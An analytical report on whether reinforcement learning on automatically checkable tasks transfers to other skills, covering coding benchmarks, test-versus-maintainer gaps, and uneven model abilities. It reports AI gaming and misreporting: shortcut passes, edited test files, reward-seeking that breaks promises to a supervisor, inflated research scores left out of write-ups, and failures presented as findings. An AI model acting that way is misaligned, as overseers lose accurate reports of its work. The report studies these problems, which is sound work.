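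The remaining 42% is the best evidence here for narrowing. Using questions from many subjects closed little of the gap, and using 46 times as many questions closed none of it. In the other direction, training on conversation improved maths and science slightly more than maths training did. Yin and colleagues found that most of the gains on checkable tasks came within the first 1,000 prompts, while conversation kept improving with more conversational prompts. This suggests that training on checkable tasks gives an early general benefit and then stops helping with conversation, as the over-optimisation claim predicts.

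The result has two weaknesses. First, the reward model and the language model that judged the conversations may favour the same style, although the gap persisted when the researchers adjusted scores on one of the two conversation benchmarks for length and formatting. Second, conversation is a lenient test of ability on uncheckable tasks because many of the requests are short and ordinary, so the result doesn't show whether maths training would improve a business plan or a long essay.

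Training on easily checked tasks can even target creativity. *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (Deshpande, Shivagunde and colleagues, 2026) trained models on Codenames, a game in which one player gives a single-word clue that should lead a partner to some words on the board and away from the others. A program can score the guesses, although a good clue requires an unusual association. After training, an eight-billion-parameter model improved modestly on eight of ten creativity benchmarks and got slightly worse at reasoning. Models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters instead improved substantially at reasoning but became less creative. This reversal with model size is a reason for caution about applying any of these results to much larger systems.

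### Does transfer grow with variety?

Developers are counting on training in thousands of environments to teach general skills. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026), a position paper, points out that people use "environment scaling" to mean three things: more attempts at the same tasks, more tasks under the same rules, and new environments with different rules. Only the last adds the kind of variety that might teach a model to cope with unfamiliar situations.

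Training a model in one environment can worsen its performance in others. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained an eight-billion-parameter model in one of four simulations (an online shop, a box-pushing puzzle, a household and a science laboratory) and tested it in the other three. In their preliminary experiments, the model succeeded more often in the environment it was trained in and less often in the others. Training on the box-pushing puzzle preserved performance in the laboratory better than training in the household did, although household and laboratory tasks involve similar actions.

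Transfer seemed to depend on how much information the model had to sort through at each step and how much planning the task required. A pattern across four environments is weak evidence, so Liu and colleagues tested one of the two factors directly by adding irrelevant details to the descriptions the model received. This consistently improved performance in other environments. Better training environments, as well as more of them, may therefore improve transfer. Having the model reason step by step during training also preserved its performance elsewhere.

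Adding training environments has improved results on untrained tasks in the few experiments that varied their number. *EnvFactory* (2026) trained models of three sizes to use software tools in 50, 75 or 85 simulated environments, and all three did better on unfamiliar tool-use tasks with each increase. Going from 75 to 85 helped less than going from 50 to 75, but it also added only 10 environments instead of 25. The gain would therefore be smaller even if every environment helped equally, so it is weak evidence for the diminishing returns that the paper reports. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems with training on 20,000 artificial problems spread across four environments. The artificial problems led to better results in maths, which neither set contained, but the sets differed in the source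 of their problems as well as in their variety.

Mixing subjects gave less consistent results. In the experiments on Guru, a model trained on all six subjects did about as well in each as a model trained only on that subject, and sometimes better. Hu and colleagues trained one model on a third of each of their three sets, and it gained 1.9 points in code but lost 2.2 in knowledge and 3.6 in maths.

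Improving on every subject in a training mixture is useful, but it doesn't establish transfer to subjects outside the mixture. Cheng and colleagues used two benchmarks that none of the six training subjects covered, IFEval (instruction following) and LiveBench (a range of tasks). At seven billion parameters, their model trained on the full Guru collection scored 35.8 on IFEval and 18.6 on LiveBench, while a model trained mainly on science and maths scored 39.6 and 19.8. At 32 billion parameters, the Guru model scored 55.5 and 34.3, compared with 55.3 and 28.3 for a maths-trained model. The extra variety gave no advantage on either benchmark at the smaller size, and an advantage only on LiveBench at the larger size.

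All these experiments are much smaller than commercial training runs. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) covers five environments and models with three and seven billion parameters. Yin and colleagues' main runs used 75,000 responses of at most 3,072 tokens each. The largest Guru run used about 4.4 million responses, and Beam's reinforcement learning used more than 100 million. More training widened the gap in the experiments of Hu and colleagues, but they kept training on a single subject, whereas a company can keep adding new ones. Larger models transferred better between causal questions, but Hu and colleagues found no clear benefit from size across subjects. It is therefore unclear whether transfer at commercial scale would be stronger or weaker than in these experiments. A direct test would hold the number of rollouts fixed, raise the number of environments from ten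 to several thousand, and have people judge the resulting models on work unlike any of the training environments.

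## When the output passes the check but fails the task

Experiments on transfer measure progress on the trained tasks with automatic checks, so their results are only as reliable as those checks. A model can learn to pass coding tests more often without writing code that a project's maintainers would accept. The tests are a proxy for what people want, like the reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Quality eventually fell in those experiments, but a test score can overstate a model's progress even while its code is still improving.

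*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a small example from jsonschema, a C++ project. The task was to write a function, LOG_WARNING, that adds the prefix "warning:" to a message and prints it to the error stream, and to use it for every warning in the project. When a warning ran over several lines, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and printed the others directly to the error stream.

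The user sees the same text either way, so both versions would pass a test of the program's output. But if someone later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a file, the first line of each long warning will go to the file and the rest will still appear on the screen. If the tests were the only reward, GRPO would give both versions the same advantage, and training would not favour the one that is easier to maintain.

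### Why more training can widen the gap

Some models can pass a coding problem's tests without solving the problem, for instance by returning fixed answers for the inputs they expect. Suppose a model solves an easy problem properly in 40% of attempts and passes by such a shortcut in 2%, while on a hard problem the figures are 1% and 2%. Proper solutions then make up 95% of the passes on the easy problem but only a third on the hard one.

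Early in training, most passes come from easy problems, so the rewards mainly reinforce proper solutions. Once the model passes the easy problems every time, training on them no longer changes it. The remaining updates come from hard problems, where most passes come from shortcuts. The pass rate keeps rising, but proper solutions account for less and less of the rise. This happens only when shortcuts are easier to find than solutions, so it need not happen with thorough tests.

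When the check is flawed, the code scores higher than it should, and a developer can fix this by improving the check and training on the same problems again. Weak transfer is a different failure, which can occur no matter how good the code becomes.

A faulty check can also make transfer look weaker than it is. If training raises a coding score by 20 points and scores on untrained tasks by 4, the transfer ratio is 0.2. But if maintainers would accept only half of the extra passing code, the real coding gain is 10 points and the ratio is 0.4.

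### Passing tests and getting merged

METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared tests with human review on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests, which it could not see, in 38% of attempts. METR then reviewed 15 of its changes by hand and judged none ready to merge.

That result sounds worse than it is, because 11 of the 15 had failed the tests as well. Even if half of all passing changes were fit to merge, a sample of four would contain none about 6% of the time. The reasons for rejection are more informative:

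| Problem found in review | Changes that failed the tests (11) | Changes that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Errors in formatting or types | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Compared with changes that failed the check, changes that passed were much more likely to do what the task required but had about as many other problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing change mergeable, about a third of the time the original work took.

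METR (2026) repeated the comparison on SWE-bench Verified with the projects' own maintainers, who did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. After METR scaled the results to the maintainers' acceptance rate for human work, the models' merge rates were on average 24 percentage points below their automatic scores. The maintainers ignored missing tests, which favoured the models, but the models could not revise a change after comments, as a human contributor usually can. METR therefore does not treat the gap as a limit on the models' ability, and expects better prompting to close much of it.

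There is only weak evidence that the gap between automatic scores and merge rates is growing. Across five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, automatic scores rose 9.6 points a year faster than merge rates, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at their release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is indistinguishable from zero. In one of the three projects, merge rates rose faster than automatic scores.

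The kinds of failure also changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more code changes that passed the tests without fixing the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. These models differ in much more than the amount of reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of further optimisation against tests.

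### Tests that reject correct solutions

Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because o3 did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of those audited, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark.

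In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One set of tests imports a function named get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails immediately. In 18.8%, the tests checked features missing from the problem description. One description covers a single bug, but the tests also check fixes for two others. Another 5.1% had other faults.

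A model can pass such tests by reproducing the original fix from its training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning used a parameter that the task did not mention, recalled from the software's release notes. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some original fixes. The best published score was already 80.9%. If 16% of the problems are nearly impossible without such knowledge, a model without it can score only about 84%, so further gains could have come largely from memorisation.

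METR's maintainers found far fewer wrongly rejected solutions. They reviewed failed changes for 27 problems and found a valid change for only one of them. However, OpenAI asked whether the tests could reject a correct solution, and METR asked whether they had rejected one good enough to merge. A model's attempt at a badly tested problem may also be wrong for other reasons.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the company's earlier recommendation of a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and estimated that about 30% of its 731 public tasks were broken. Reviewers working with AI agents counted 200 broken tasks, and a separate team of engineers counted 249. The best models' pass rate on the full set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even if only 200 tasks were broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least 56 of them.

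Some of those passes may be incomplete solutions, since the engineers judged that 9.4% of all the tasks had tests that covered too little of the requested feature. A model trained to pass such tests would learn to stop before the feature is complete. Tests that require a name the task doesn't mention would reward guessing or remembering that name, and penalise correct solutions that use a different one.

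### Grading what maintainers care about

Developers can respond with checks that cover more of what maintainers want. For FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task. They separated criteria that would block a merge from those that would only make a change better or worse. A change that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and any other change receives a weighted total of the criteria it meets.

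The methods that Lu and colleagues describe go well beyond ordinary tests:

- **Testing the model's tests.** A program runs them on the original, broken code, where they should fail. A test that passes there can't detect the bug.
- **Limiting the scope.** Another check can reject a change that touches too many lines or unrelated files.
- **Adapting the tests.** A language model adjusts the tests to the names used in the solution, which would deal with the get_annotation problem.
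- **Reviewing the style.** A language model judges whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions.

Each task's author also tries to pass the task with a deliberately bad solution, and to write a good but unusual solution that the grading wrongly rejects. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, looks for new ways to exploit the grading criteria.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) raised the standard further, with 43% more blocking criteria per task and more emphasis on thoroughness. If a request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a similar piece of code nearby, for example, a thorough model should fix both. Scores fell for every model listed, but by very different amounts:

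| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Score on version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Kimi K3 was 10 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 on the older version and 28 points behind on the new one. The wider gap could mean that some models had learned to meet narrow, explicit requirements and struggled with unstated ones. But the new tasks are also larger, with reference solutions that change 89% more lines on average, and the difference in size alone could explain the wider gap.

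In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. The share of its changes that maintainers would merge can be higher than this score, because a change that clears every blocking criterion may still earn less than full marks. At least 49.1% of the model's changes must have cleared those criteria. If those changes earned 80% of the available points on average, the share would be about 61%.

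Models can therefore already meet a demanding standard of quality on many coding tasks, which counts against the idea that automatic checks have limited them to merely passing tests. Developers could also use such grading as a training reward, but they would have to prevent models from exploiting the language-model reviewers, as models trained on rubrics have done.

### Learning what the grader rewards

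Better checks would help less if training taught a model to satisfy whatever grader it expects, rather than do what the user wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A reward-seeking model changes its behaviour when its expectations about the grader change. Reward hacking is a specific way of getting the reward, such as editing the test file, and a model can learn one such trick without being reward-seeking more generally.

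The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. A reward-seeking model looks the same as a helpful one as long as the grader rewards what the user wants, so the researchers had to create cases where the grader's criteria and the user's wishes conflicted.

They fine-tuned one copy of each checkpoint on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents describing a grader that rewards one kind of behaviour and an OpenAI leadership that prefers the opposite. A second copy was fine-tuned on documents with the two preferences swapped. If each copy showed more of the behaviour its grader rewarded than the other copy did, the grader had more influence than the leadership. The researchers kept the preferences out of the prompt because a capable model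 might recognise such a prompt as a test.

In one experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by using it. The share of attempts in which it broke the promise was:

| Checkpoint | Documents in which the grader rewards completion | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
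| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 to 78 points during training. The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it learned from any documents, so by default it acted much as if the grader rewarded completion.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during training relative to the influence of users, the leadership and EU law (included as a control). The balance among the other three changed much less, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints had simply become better at applying what they read. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, but results were mixed on the other two.

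These experiments measured behaviour rather than how much the models reasoned about the grader, though Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which such reasoning increased over the same run. In their own tests for reward-seeking, two checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but chose their final action to satisfy it in 39% to 42%. Reading a model's reasoning would therefore miss some cases. In a more obvious case, a user asked for an odd number, but the model gave an even one because it had seen data indicating that the grader rewarded even numbers.

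Training can favour reward-seeking even when most checks are accurate. If 95 of 100 tasks have accurate checks, a model that does what the user wants and a model that does what it predicts the grader will reward can earn the same reward on those 95. Training then favours the second model because it earns more on the other five. Adding environments with accurate checks would make the faulty ones rarer, but would not penalise reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues make the same point about expanding the range of training tasks.

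Reward hacking learned on a narrow set of tasks can also carry over to new choices, even where useful skills transfer poorly. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used reinforcement learning on coding tasks to produce two models that edited the test files. Højmark and colleagues then tested how strongly the grader's preference affected one of the models' style choices, using documents that never mentioned test files. The average effect rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the hacking version, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

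The evidence that reward-seeking grows during ordinary training comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The checkpoints also lacked the safety training that a released model would receive. Fine-tuning on invented documents may have changed the models in other ways, but this would explain the trend only if it affected the late checkpoints more than the early ones.

Rates of visible misconduct have not fallen with every new model release. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which found more cheating than METR had detected in any other public model with the same agent software. A low rate would be encouraging, but it can also mean that the model recognised the test. When the researchers stated a conflict between grader and user in the prompt, GPT-5.5 identified it as a test and followed the user rather than the grader. Repeating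 the invented-documents experiment on newer models would be more informative, because a model that reliably keeps its promises should do so regardless of which behaviour it has learned the grader rewards.

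## Uneven abilities in the strongest models

If reinforcement learning narrows models, the strongest ones should be furthest ahead on work a program can check, and that lead should grow as developers spend more on this training. The best-known results of 2026 fit this prediction, since they came from mathematics. But models also do badly at some work that is easy to check and fairly well at some that isn't.

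### Proofs and calculations

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), though the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit for the method. On 24 November, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Gil Kalai's *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (2026) discusses the result. On 4 December, OpenAI announced "exotic" four-dimensional spheres, which match the ordinary sphere continuously but not smoothly, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). Proof-checking programs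 accepted the main result in each case.

Physics calculations are nearly as easy to check. *TheoPhysEval* (2026) gave agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics and the tools a physicist would have, and graded only the final answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right, for under $3 each on average. A typical problem would take a leading expert up to a day. Several correct answers were first marked wrong because the human solutions contained errors. Unlike many benchmarks, the collection keeps problems that agents can already solve, so its scores are not artificially low.

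Scores are lower when graders also assess the argument. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 63 problems in which a model must derive a published result and 43 in which it must work out what follows if the theory's assumptions change. Each part of a problem has its own rubric. The best scores among five models were 68% on the first kind and 74% on the second. Four of the models did better on the second kind when they had access to tools, but they still made conceptual errors and left out parts of the argument.

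Some of the difference arises because errors add up across the parts of a problem. A model that gets each of five parts right 94% of the time will get the whole problem right only 73% of the time. The models and problems also differed between the two tests, and physics graders make mistakes. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts regrade answers, and found that some evaluations were broken and that models had nearly mastered some leading benchmarks. The gap between correct answers and complete arguments may therefore be smaller than these scores suggest.

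### Research without an answer key

AI research is a natural place to look for weaknesses because it combines programming with decisions about what to try. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, in which Epoch AI asked agents to invent a post-training method that would beat SDPO, a strong existing method from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* that the models had not seen. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

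Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of that gain, apparently by copying earlier methods, but it made training much slower. At equal training time, and excluding the part of the gain that came from a trick, it achieved 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

The trick was to repeat nearly identical training runs and report the best. If the scores of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five will be about 1.2 points too high on average. Both models recognised in their reasoning that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol did not mention them in its write-up.

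The goal was a benchmark score, which a program can measure, but practising the task would take a lot of compute. A group of eight attempts at 3,000 GPU-hours each takes 24,000 GPU-hours, so a reinforcement learning budget as large as Beam's would cover fewer than 300 groups. This failure may come from the burden of repetition that Patel describes for computer use, rather than from the lack of a verifier.

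A shortage of ideas explains only part of the result. GPT-6 Astra, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it and gave up after several failed experiments. SDPO is a high standard, though, because it worked well enough to publish. Most human attempts at a new training method would probably fall short of it too.

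Agents did far better in an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 and describes again in *When AI builds itself*. The problem was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A team of agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

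Both experiments gave the agents a number to improve. *Shadow evaluations* test research questions that have no such number. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents received the central question of an unpublished paper, along with six days and thousands of dollars of compute. The unpublished paper's authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either of the two questions. The companion essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that tests limited to easily verified tasks have encouraged speculation that AI is about to automate its own development.

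The over-optimisation claim predicts that contrast, which appears within a single project, with the same agents and the same budget. But two projects are a very small sample, and authors who have already answered a question in their own way may undervalue another approach.

Epoch AI found a milder version of the same contrast in tasks done by its own staff. It gave six models 11 of these tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria for acceptable human work. Models did better at clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than at tasks that call for judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a finding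 about the models.

None of the outputs would have passed as an employee's work without revision. In a later round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again found no model that met the standard. The average is somewhat too pessimistic because Epoch AI had removed a chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and removing each task that a model masters leaves only those on which models fall short.

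### OpenAI's own research tasks

Developers can see the outcomes of thousands of real tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often coding agents complete work for the company's researchers without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated success rate between 1 August and 18 October was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

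These two figures are the reverse of what one would expect if checkability decided how good models are. A program can compare the output of new serving code with that of the old code, and measure how fast the new code runs. Watching a training run takes more judgement. A sudden rise in the loss may be a fault or may pass by itself, and it can take days to find out that the agent missed something.

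Several ordinary differences between the tasks could explain the order. Monitoring may be easy because most runs usually have no problem, so an agent is often right to report nothing. Serving code has to fit into a large system, with limits on memory and delay that the person asking may not state. Cognition, which works on coding agents, reports that they struggle to infer what users intend and to respect unstated constraints. The tasks may also differ in length. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, but only 35% of those that would take four to eight.

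Results vary widely even within code that has to run fast. Anthropic asks each new model to make a small AI model's training program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The average speedup rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times.

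| Work | Possible check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Physics calculations | Final answer | 49 of 50 correct |
| Speeding up a small training program | Timing and fixed tests | About 52 times faster |
| Monitoring training runs | Whether problems later appear | 79% success |
| Epoch AI's office tasks | Rubric and human reviewer | 65% of criteria met |
| Writing inference and serving code | Tests and speed measurements | 25% success |
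| Inventing a post-training method | Benchmark score after a training run | 15% of the human method's gain |

The results are in different units, so the table can't rank the tasks exactly, but the two lowest entries both have measurable outcomes. Serving code may well not be really checkable, since its tests don't cover everything that matters in a live system. But this does little to defend the claim if people decide which tasks are checkable only after seeing where models fail.

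Researchers could avoid this by rating tasks for checkability first. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and scored each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. Comparing these scores with independent ratings of how easily and quickly each task can be checked would show whether the more checkable tasks are also the more automated ones.

OpenAI's figures for March are lower, at 23% for the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% for the longer ones. Both groups gained about 22 points in seven months. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the increase does not measure ability alone.

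### Ability profiles up to o3

A more systematic approach is to measure many abilities on a common scale and see whether they are drifting apart. ADeLe, an automated method, rates how much of each ability a test question demands, then infers a model's level in each one from its answers. Higher levels stand for abilities that fewer people have. In *AI in 2025*, Leech gives the spread of these levels, as a standard deviation, for four OpenAI models:

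| Model | Abilities lower than in the previous model | Spread of abilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | None | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 | None | 0.83 |
| o1 | None | 0.83 |
| o3 | 11% | 0.89 |

The last row fits the claim, because o3 had much more reinforcement learning than o1. But the spread did not change with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and by far the largest increase, 0.33, came between GPT-3 and GPT-4, when post-training was still a small part of the total. Pre-training can evidently make a model more uneven too.

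The spread can widen even when every ability improves. For example, a 7% rise in every ability would have widened it from 0.83 to 0.89. The 11% of abilities that fell are therefore better evidence of loss than the wider spread. But that 11% could be as few as one ability out of nine, and the table gives no margins of error, so one or two noisy estimates might account for it.

These profiles date from 2025 and end with o3, several generations before GPT-6 Astra. Leech's overall impression of that year was that models improved at what developers had explicitly optimised, such as coding and vision, but not hugely at anything else. He considered Grok 4, a major test of scaling up RLVR, the most uneven model, but the profiles don't include it.

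### One curve or two

In June 2026, Anthropic and Toby Ord disagreed about whether less checkable skills are keeping up with more checkable ones. Anthropic published *When AI builds itself* at the start of the month, and Axios covered it on 4 June in *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). Anthropic holds that every capability it can measure has followed the same curve, including "squishier" ones such as code quality and success on open-ended tasks, and that the curve has not yet bent.

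Engineers sometimes give Claude a problem without a clear specification and aren't sure what the answer looks like. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate in the most open-ended of these sessions reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judged whether each session had clearly succeeded without corrections from the user. Anthropic notes that changes in the mix of work can also affect the rate in the short term.

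A task can have open-ended instructions and still produce a result that is easy to check. In Anthropic's example, an upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the machines with little explanation. Claude found the single debugging setting responsible, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anyone could check the result by seeing whether the jobs still crashed, even though nobody could have written down the method in advance. The rise to 76% is therefore better evidence that models can handle vague requests than that they produce good work when the results can't be checked.

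A second measurement tests something closer to judgement. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared the suggestion with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026, or about 17 more.

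This set was designed to contain poor choices by the researchers, so 64% doesn't mean that the model had better judgement than they did. Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, and the models won only about 20% of the time. That figure is biased the other way, since a strong choice is hard to beat. Neither percentage shows how the model would compare on ordinary decisions. The improvement between models on the same 129 moments is meaningful if the judge is reliable, though a judge from the same family of models may be biased towards their choices.

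Ord replied that less checkable skills follow a different curve, with a lower plateau. This is hard to rule out with early data. Suppose that two skills follow the S-shaped formula that Khatri and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning, starting from zero with *B* = 1. One has a ceiling of 90% and reaches half of it after 9 units of compute. The other has a ceiling of 60% and reaches half of it after 6 units. Their scores are:

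| Units of compute | Ceiling of 90% | Ceiling of 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 3 | 23% | 20% |
| 9 | 45% | 36% |
| 90 | 82% | 56% |

Up to 3 units, the difference between the two skills is too small to detect with a test that has a margin of error of a few points. Someone tracking both would reasonably conclude that they followed the same curve.

Anthropic's figures limit how low the plateau can be for some skills. If the judge is reliable, a 76% success rate on open-ended engineering rules out a ceiling of 60%, but not one of 85%. Anthropic acknowledges that its curves may turn out to be S-shaped, and that more compute and data might not produce the judgement of a great researcher. It considers this unlikely, and compares research taste with skills such as explaining why a joke is funny, which models once lacked and later acquired.

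It is also unclear what caused the improvement, because the models that Anthropic compared may differ in pre-training as well as in reinforcement learning. If better pre-training improved the less checkable skills, those skills could keep improving for years without any transfer from checkable tasks.

### Training choices and missing pictures

An uneven profile can reflect what developers chose to work on. Altman described this kind of choice in his remarks about GPT-5.2's neglected writing. A company that sells mostly to programmers would put coding first even if essays were just as easy to grade. Such neglect is easier to fix than a limit on transfer, because the developer only has to start training the neglected skill. For example, Zhang and colleagues trained a Qwen model on problems their own system produced, and the model's accuracy on FrontierScience, a science benchmark from OpenAI,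 rose from 61% to 72%.

Vision is the clearest case of models being weak at something easy to check. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) consists of 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into 136 families of closely related versions. Across 18 models, accuracy on the original question of each family ranged from 98% for mathematics and algorithms to 83% for vision. People's accuracy followed the reverse order. Over 19 narrower categories, the accuracy of people and models had a rank correlation of −0.64, so models tended to do worse where people did better.

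All these questions have definite answers, so the lack of a verifier can't explain the difference between mathematics and vision. Mistakes in reading pictures accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. This may be because the model misreads the picture at the start and then reasons at length about the wrong thing.

*StateSight* (2026) provides similar evidence. It tested models and 30 adults on three kinds of visual puzzle with answers that a program can match exactly, and identified puzzles that were easy for people but hard for models. The models' most common error was misperceiving or wrongly reconstructing the picture, ahead of faulty reasoning. A shortage of good visual material in pre-training would produce this pattern, and Patel suspects a similar shortage for computer use. If that is the cause, the remedy is broader pre-training,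 though reinforcement learning on visual tasks might also help.

The weakness is also smaller in the best models. The top five answered 96% to 98% of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam* correctly on a single try. The question writers were trying to make models fail, so the test exaggerates how often models make errors on ordinary pictures.

### Measurement and unreleased models

Work that is hard to check is also hard to score, so models can look worse or better at it than they are. A grader may reject an unusual but good research plan, or approve a polished one that would never work. Random grading errors also pull scores towards the middle. If a grader rejects one in five good outputs and approves one in five bad ones, a model whose work is good 95% of the time will score 77%, while one whose work is good half the time will still score 50%. The first model's lead shrinks from 45 points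 to 27. Exact checks don't make these errors, so part of the gap between models' scores on proofs and on research plans may come from the grading.

The problem is getting worse as tasks get longer. In the METR report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. If a test takes a skilled person a week, someone has to spend that week on it to set the human standard, and experts have to spend time grading the results.

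Comparisons between proofs and other work usually also involve unequal effort. If all 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for the full 88 hours, they spent 880,000 agent-hours on it. InnovationEval gave each model 3,000 GPU-hours, and Epoch AI's office tasks were ordinary pieces of work. Efforts on the larger scale are worthwhile in mathematics because a proof checker can pick out one success among thousands of failures. If 10,000 agents wrote business plans, someone would have to read them all. Easy checking can therefore make a system look far stronger in mathematics even if the underlying model is no narrower than before.

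The exotic spheres result came from an internal OpenAI model, whereas Epoch AI tested publicly available ones. The internal model might be equally far ahead at planning research, or it might be a specialist. Leech suggested in 2025 that companies may be focusing on automating AI research with models they don't release. Outsiders would then see little improvement beyond coding, and could mistake a choice about what to release for a limit on what the training can teach.

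## How weak transfer would limit general progress

A model can have uneven abilities and still be improving at everything. How much weak transfer limits general progress depends on how much pre-training and post-training each add per unit of compute, and on how much of what people value can be checked. A simple calculation relates these quantities, using illustrative assumptions for the numbers because nobody has published measurements for a leading model.

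### The break-even point

Let checkable tasks make up a share *w* of what people want from a model. One more unit of post-training compute raises scores on these tasks by *g* points and scores on all other tasks by *t* × *g* points, where *t* is the transfer ratio. One more unit of pre-training raises every score by *p* points. Post-training is then the better use of the next unit as long as

*g*(*w* + (1 − *w*)*t*) > *p*

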